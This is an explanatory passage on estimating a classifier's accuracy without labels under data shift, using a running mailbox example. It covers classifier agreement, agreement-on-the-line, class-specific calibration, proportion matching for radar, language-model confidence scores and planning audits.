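Suppose the agreement shares are 86%, 77% and 74%. The right-hand side is then 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48 = 0.81, so 1 − 2*e*₁ is 0.9 and the first classifier is wrong on 5% of the messages. The other two are wrong on 10% and 20%.

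The calculation underestimates the error rate when the classifiers' errors are positively correlated. Suppose two classifiers each err on 10% of the messages, and half of each one's errors are shared. They are both wrong on 5% of the messages and only one is wrong on 10%, so they agree on 90%. The formula then gives an error rate of 5.3%, about half the true figure. Two copies of the same classifier would agree on every message, so the formula would give an error rate of zero.

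Models that share training data often share errors. In an extreme example from public test results, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two language models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions were about 22% of the test, and comparing the two models would have revealed almost none of these errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that when the data shift, agreement may even rise while the predictions are consistently wrong.

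Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, get more information from rules that connect the labels. In their main test, six classifiers from a project that collects facts from text judged whether noun phrases belonged to each of seven categories, such as birds, fish, cities and lakes. Nothing is both a bird and a city, so if one classifier labels a phrase a bird and another labels it a city, at least one is wrong. A program looks for the error rates and true answers that best fit the rules and all the classifiers' outputs.

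On about 554,000 phrases, the method's estimates of the six error rates were off by a total of 0.152, an average of about 2.5 percentage points per classifier. The best competing method was off by 0.229 and a simple majority vote by 0.238. Platanios and colleagues also note that without such rules, swapping every answer and every error rate for its opposite fits the data equally well. This is the ambiguity between 10% and 90% described above, and they resolve it by assuming that most classifiers are better than chance.

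### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a pattern that doesn't require independent errors. When many neural networks are plotted by their accuracy on old and new data, the points often fall close to a straight line. When they do, pairs of networks plotted by how often they agree on the old and new data fall on almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the second plot can be used to estimate the line in the first.

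Both axes use the probit scale, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 90% becomes 1.28. On one set of newly collected pictures, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 90% accuracy on the old pictures, this line gives 0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205, or about 0.89, on the new ones, which is an accuracy of 81.4%. The line through the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

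The best version of Baek and colleagues' method, which also uses each network's agreement with the others, was off by 0.3 to 2.1 points on seven of the eight shifts where the pattern held, and by 3.9 points on the eighth. Thresholded confidence was off by 0.7 to 4.4 points on the same eight shifts.

The owner can also check whether to trust the estimate, because if the pairs don't fall on a line, accuracy probably doesn't either. The pairs didn't fall on a line for images of cancer tissue from other hospitals or for photographs from wildlife cameras. On these images, the method's estimates were off by about 5 points, compared with about 12 for thresholded confidence, although plain average confidence did slightly better on the wildlife photographs (4.5 points).

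The agreement line matches the accuracy line only for neural networks. With random forests and other older kinds of classifier, it had a different slope or intercept. The method also needs at least three models, but they can be versions saved while training a single network. With such versions, the error was 2.2 points on one shift and 3.6 on another, somewhat more than with separately trained networks.

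*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the result to large models adapted to a task, including language models that answer questions. On image tests, its estimates were off by about 2% to 15% of the true accuracy, slightly better than thresholded confidence. The results for several of these tests exclude shifts on which agreement did not follow a line.

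### Why no method works in general

Measuring a classifier's accuracy on new messages requires their true labels, which are missing. A method that estimates accuracy must therefore assume some connection between the old labels and the new ones, and different assumptions can lead to different estimates from the same data.

Suppose a spam filter labels every message with a link as spam and every other message as genuine. In 1,000 old messages, 500 were spam, of which 450 had links, and 500 were genuine, of which 100 had links. The filter was right 85% of the time. Among 1,000 new messages, 760 have links, and the owner knows nothing else about them. At least three accounts fit this observation:

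- Messages with links are as likely to be spam as before, but there are more of them. The filter is right on about 622 messages with links and 213 without, an accuracy of 83.5%.
- Spam looks as it did before, but there is more of it. Then 800 of the new messages are spam and 200 are genuine, and the filter is right on 720 and 160 of them, an accuracy of 88%.
- The owner has subscribed to newsletters, and most of the new links are in genuine messages. Accuracy could be far below either figure.

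Garg and colleagues prove more generally that even someone who knew the old data, its labels, and the new inputs perfectly could work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if their assumptions determined how likely each label is for each new input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data. No method works for every kind of shift, and a method that is always right under the first account above will be wrong under the second.

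In practice, people usually make the first assumption, that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most estimation methods rely on strong assumptions about where a change comes from. It studies cases where the population changes and the data also become faulty, for instance through recording errors.

### Results from medical imaging and radar

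Two studies from 2026 improve on the standard methods by using the classes as well as the scores. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the scores separately for each class, because classifiers tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single correction for all classes can hide this. Suppose 80% of the predictions are "cars", with an average score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 90%, and 20% are "religion", with an average score of 0.60 and an accuracy of 80%. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 88%, so the scores look accurate overall. If the two predictions become equally common, and the average score and accuracy for each stay the same, the true accuracy is 85% but the average confidence is 77.5%. With separate corrections, the estimate is 85%.

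Li and colleagues tested this idea on photographs of skin lesions from seven other collections and on two standard picture sets that they had deliberately unbalanced. Class-specific versions of four existing methods reduced the average error of the accuracy estimate from 6.64 to 5.81 points. Averaging the output of three methods, most of them class-specific, reduced it to 3.09, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method.

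The estimates were much worse for sensitivity, the share of each class that the classifier finds. The new method only reduced the error from 19.4 points to 15.8. A hospital could therefore have a fair estimate of overall accuracy without knowing how many melanomas the program misses. Li and colleagues designed the method for changes of scanner or site. They advise users to make sure the patients are similar and the labels mean the same thing in both places, and to check a small labelled sample if the shift is severe.

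Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, assume that the true class proportions stay the same as in training. Their method assigns each new item to a class so that the totals match those proportions and the average probability the classifier gave to the assigned classes is as high as possible. The estimated error rate is 1 minus that average.

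Suppose a mailbox has always been half cars and half religion, and a classifier labels ten new messages from it, eight as cars and two as religion, each with a confidence of 0.9. Average confidence puts the error rate at 10%. But if these ten messages are also split evenly, at least three of the "cars" labels must be wrong. The program moves three messages to religion, counting each as 0.9 of an error, and leaves the other seven, counting each as 0.1. The total is 3.4 errors in ten messages, an estimated error rate of 34%.

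Zang and colleagues tested this on 71 recordings of radar echoes from the sea. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and applied each to the other 70. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, with equal weight for each range of true error rates so that severe failures count as much as mild ones.

| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
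| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Matching the training proportions | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Matching the proportions, with a cut-off on the costs | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The score-based methods did worst on the recordings where the detector failed most often, because the detector stayed confident when it was wrong. Operators most need a warning about these recordings.

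The new method depends on class proportions staying stable, which may be a reasonable assumption for a fixed radar but is doubtful for a mailbox. If the owner buys a car and the true split becomes eight to two, all ten labels could be right and the method would still estimate an error rate of 34%.

### Tests on language models

When a language model does the classifying, the estimate depends on where the confidence score comes from. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested 11 open models on five sets of texts with between 3 and 151 possible labels. Scores based on token probabilities separated right from wrong labels with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and repeated sampling. Ties in stated confidence can also leave the thresholded method without a cut-off that has the right share of messages below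 it.

*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) tested thresholded confidence on 3,465 pairings of a language model with a set of labelled examples. The median error ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on how the method summarised the model's uncertainty over the tokens of its answer. Even with the best version, it would be hard to distinguish a classifier that is 90% accurate from one that is 84% accurate.

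Another approach estimates a model's accuracy from the known accuracies of other models. *Operadic consistency* (2026) measures how consistent a model's answers are on questions that take several steps of reasoning. Using twelve models, it fits a line from consistency to accuracy on eleven of them and predicts the accuracy of the twelfth, with an average error of about 3.0 points. The method needs no labels from the new model, but the questions must already be labelled, because it uses the other eleven models' true accuracies on them.

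Corrections learned on one set of questions can fail on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree. When calibrated on mathematics problems in one group of languages and tested in another, the method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A version that predicted agreement from the token probabilities did well on familiar data, but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities on a different set of mathematics problems.

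### Deciding when to run an audit

These estimates take almost no work, so the owner can compute them every week and use them to decide when to label more messages. In the running example, the average confidence of 10,000 messages varies by only about 0.14 percentage points through chance. A fall of one point from one month to the next is therefore a real change in the scores, and the fall from 90% to 87% in the first example is a clear reason for an audit. With only 500 new messages, the chance variation is about 0.6 points, so a one-point fall is weak evidence of a change.

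The size of the fall in scores is a poor guide to the new accuracy, but the scores can help plan the audit. If the low band has grown from 10% to 18% of the messages, the owner should give it a larger share of the checks. The number of messages filed under each topic is also worth watching. If the classifier suddenly files twice as many messages under computers, either the mail or the classifier has changed, and reading 20 of those messages will probably show which.

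Agreement can also help someone choose among several classifiers. If pairs of neural networks fall on a line when their agreement on the new data is plotted against their agreement on the old data, Baek and colleagues suggest picking the network with the highest accuracy on the old data, since it will probably also be the most accurate on the new data. This requires only ranking the models, which is easier than estimating their accuracy.

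The second example lost 5.6 points of accuracy without any change in the scores, so the owner should also check about 100 random high-band messages every month, whatever the estimates show. At a minute each, that takes less than two hours. The owner can then add these labelled messages to the old ones, so that the next month's estimates use more recent data.
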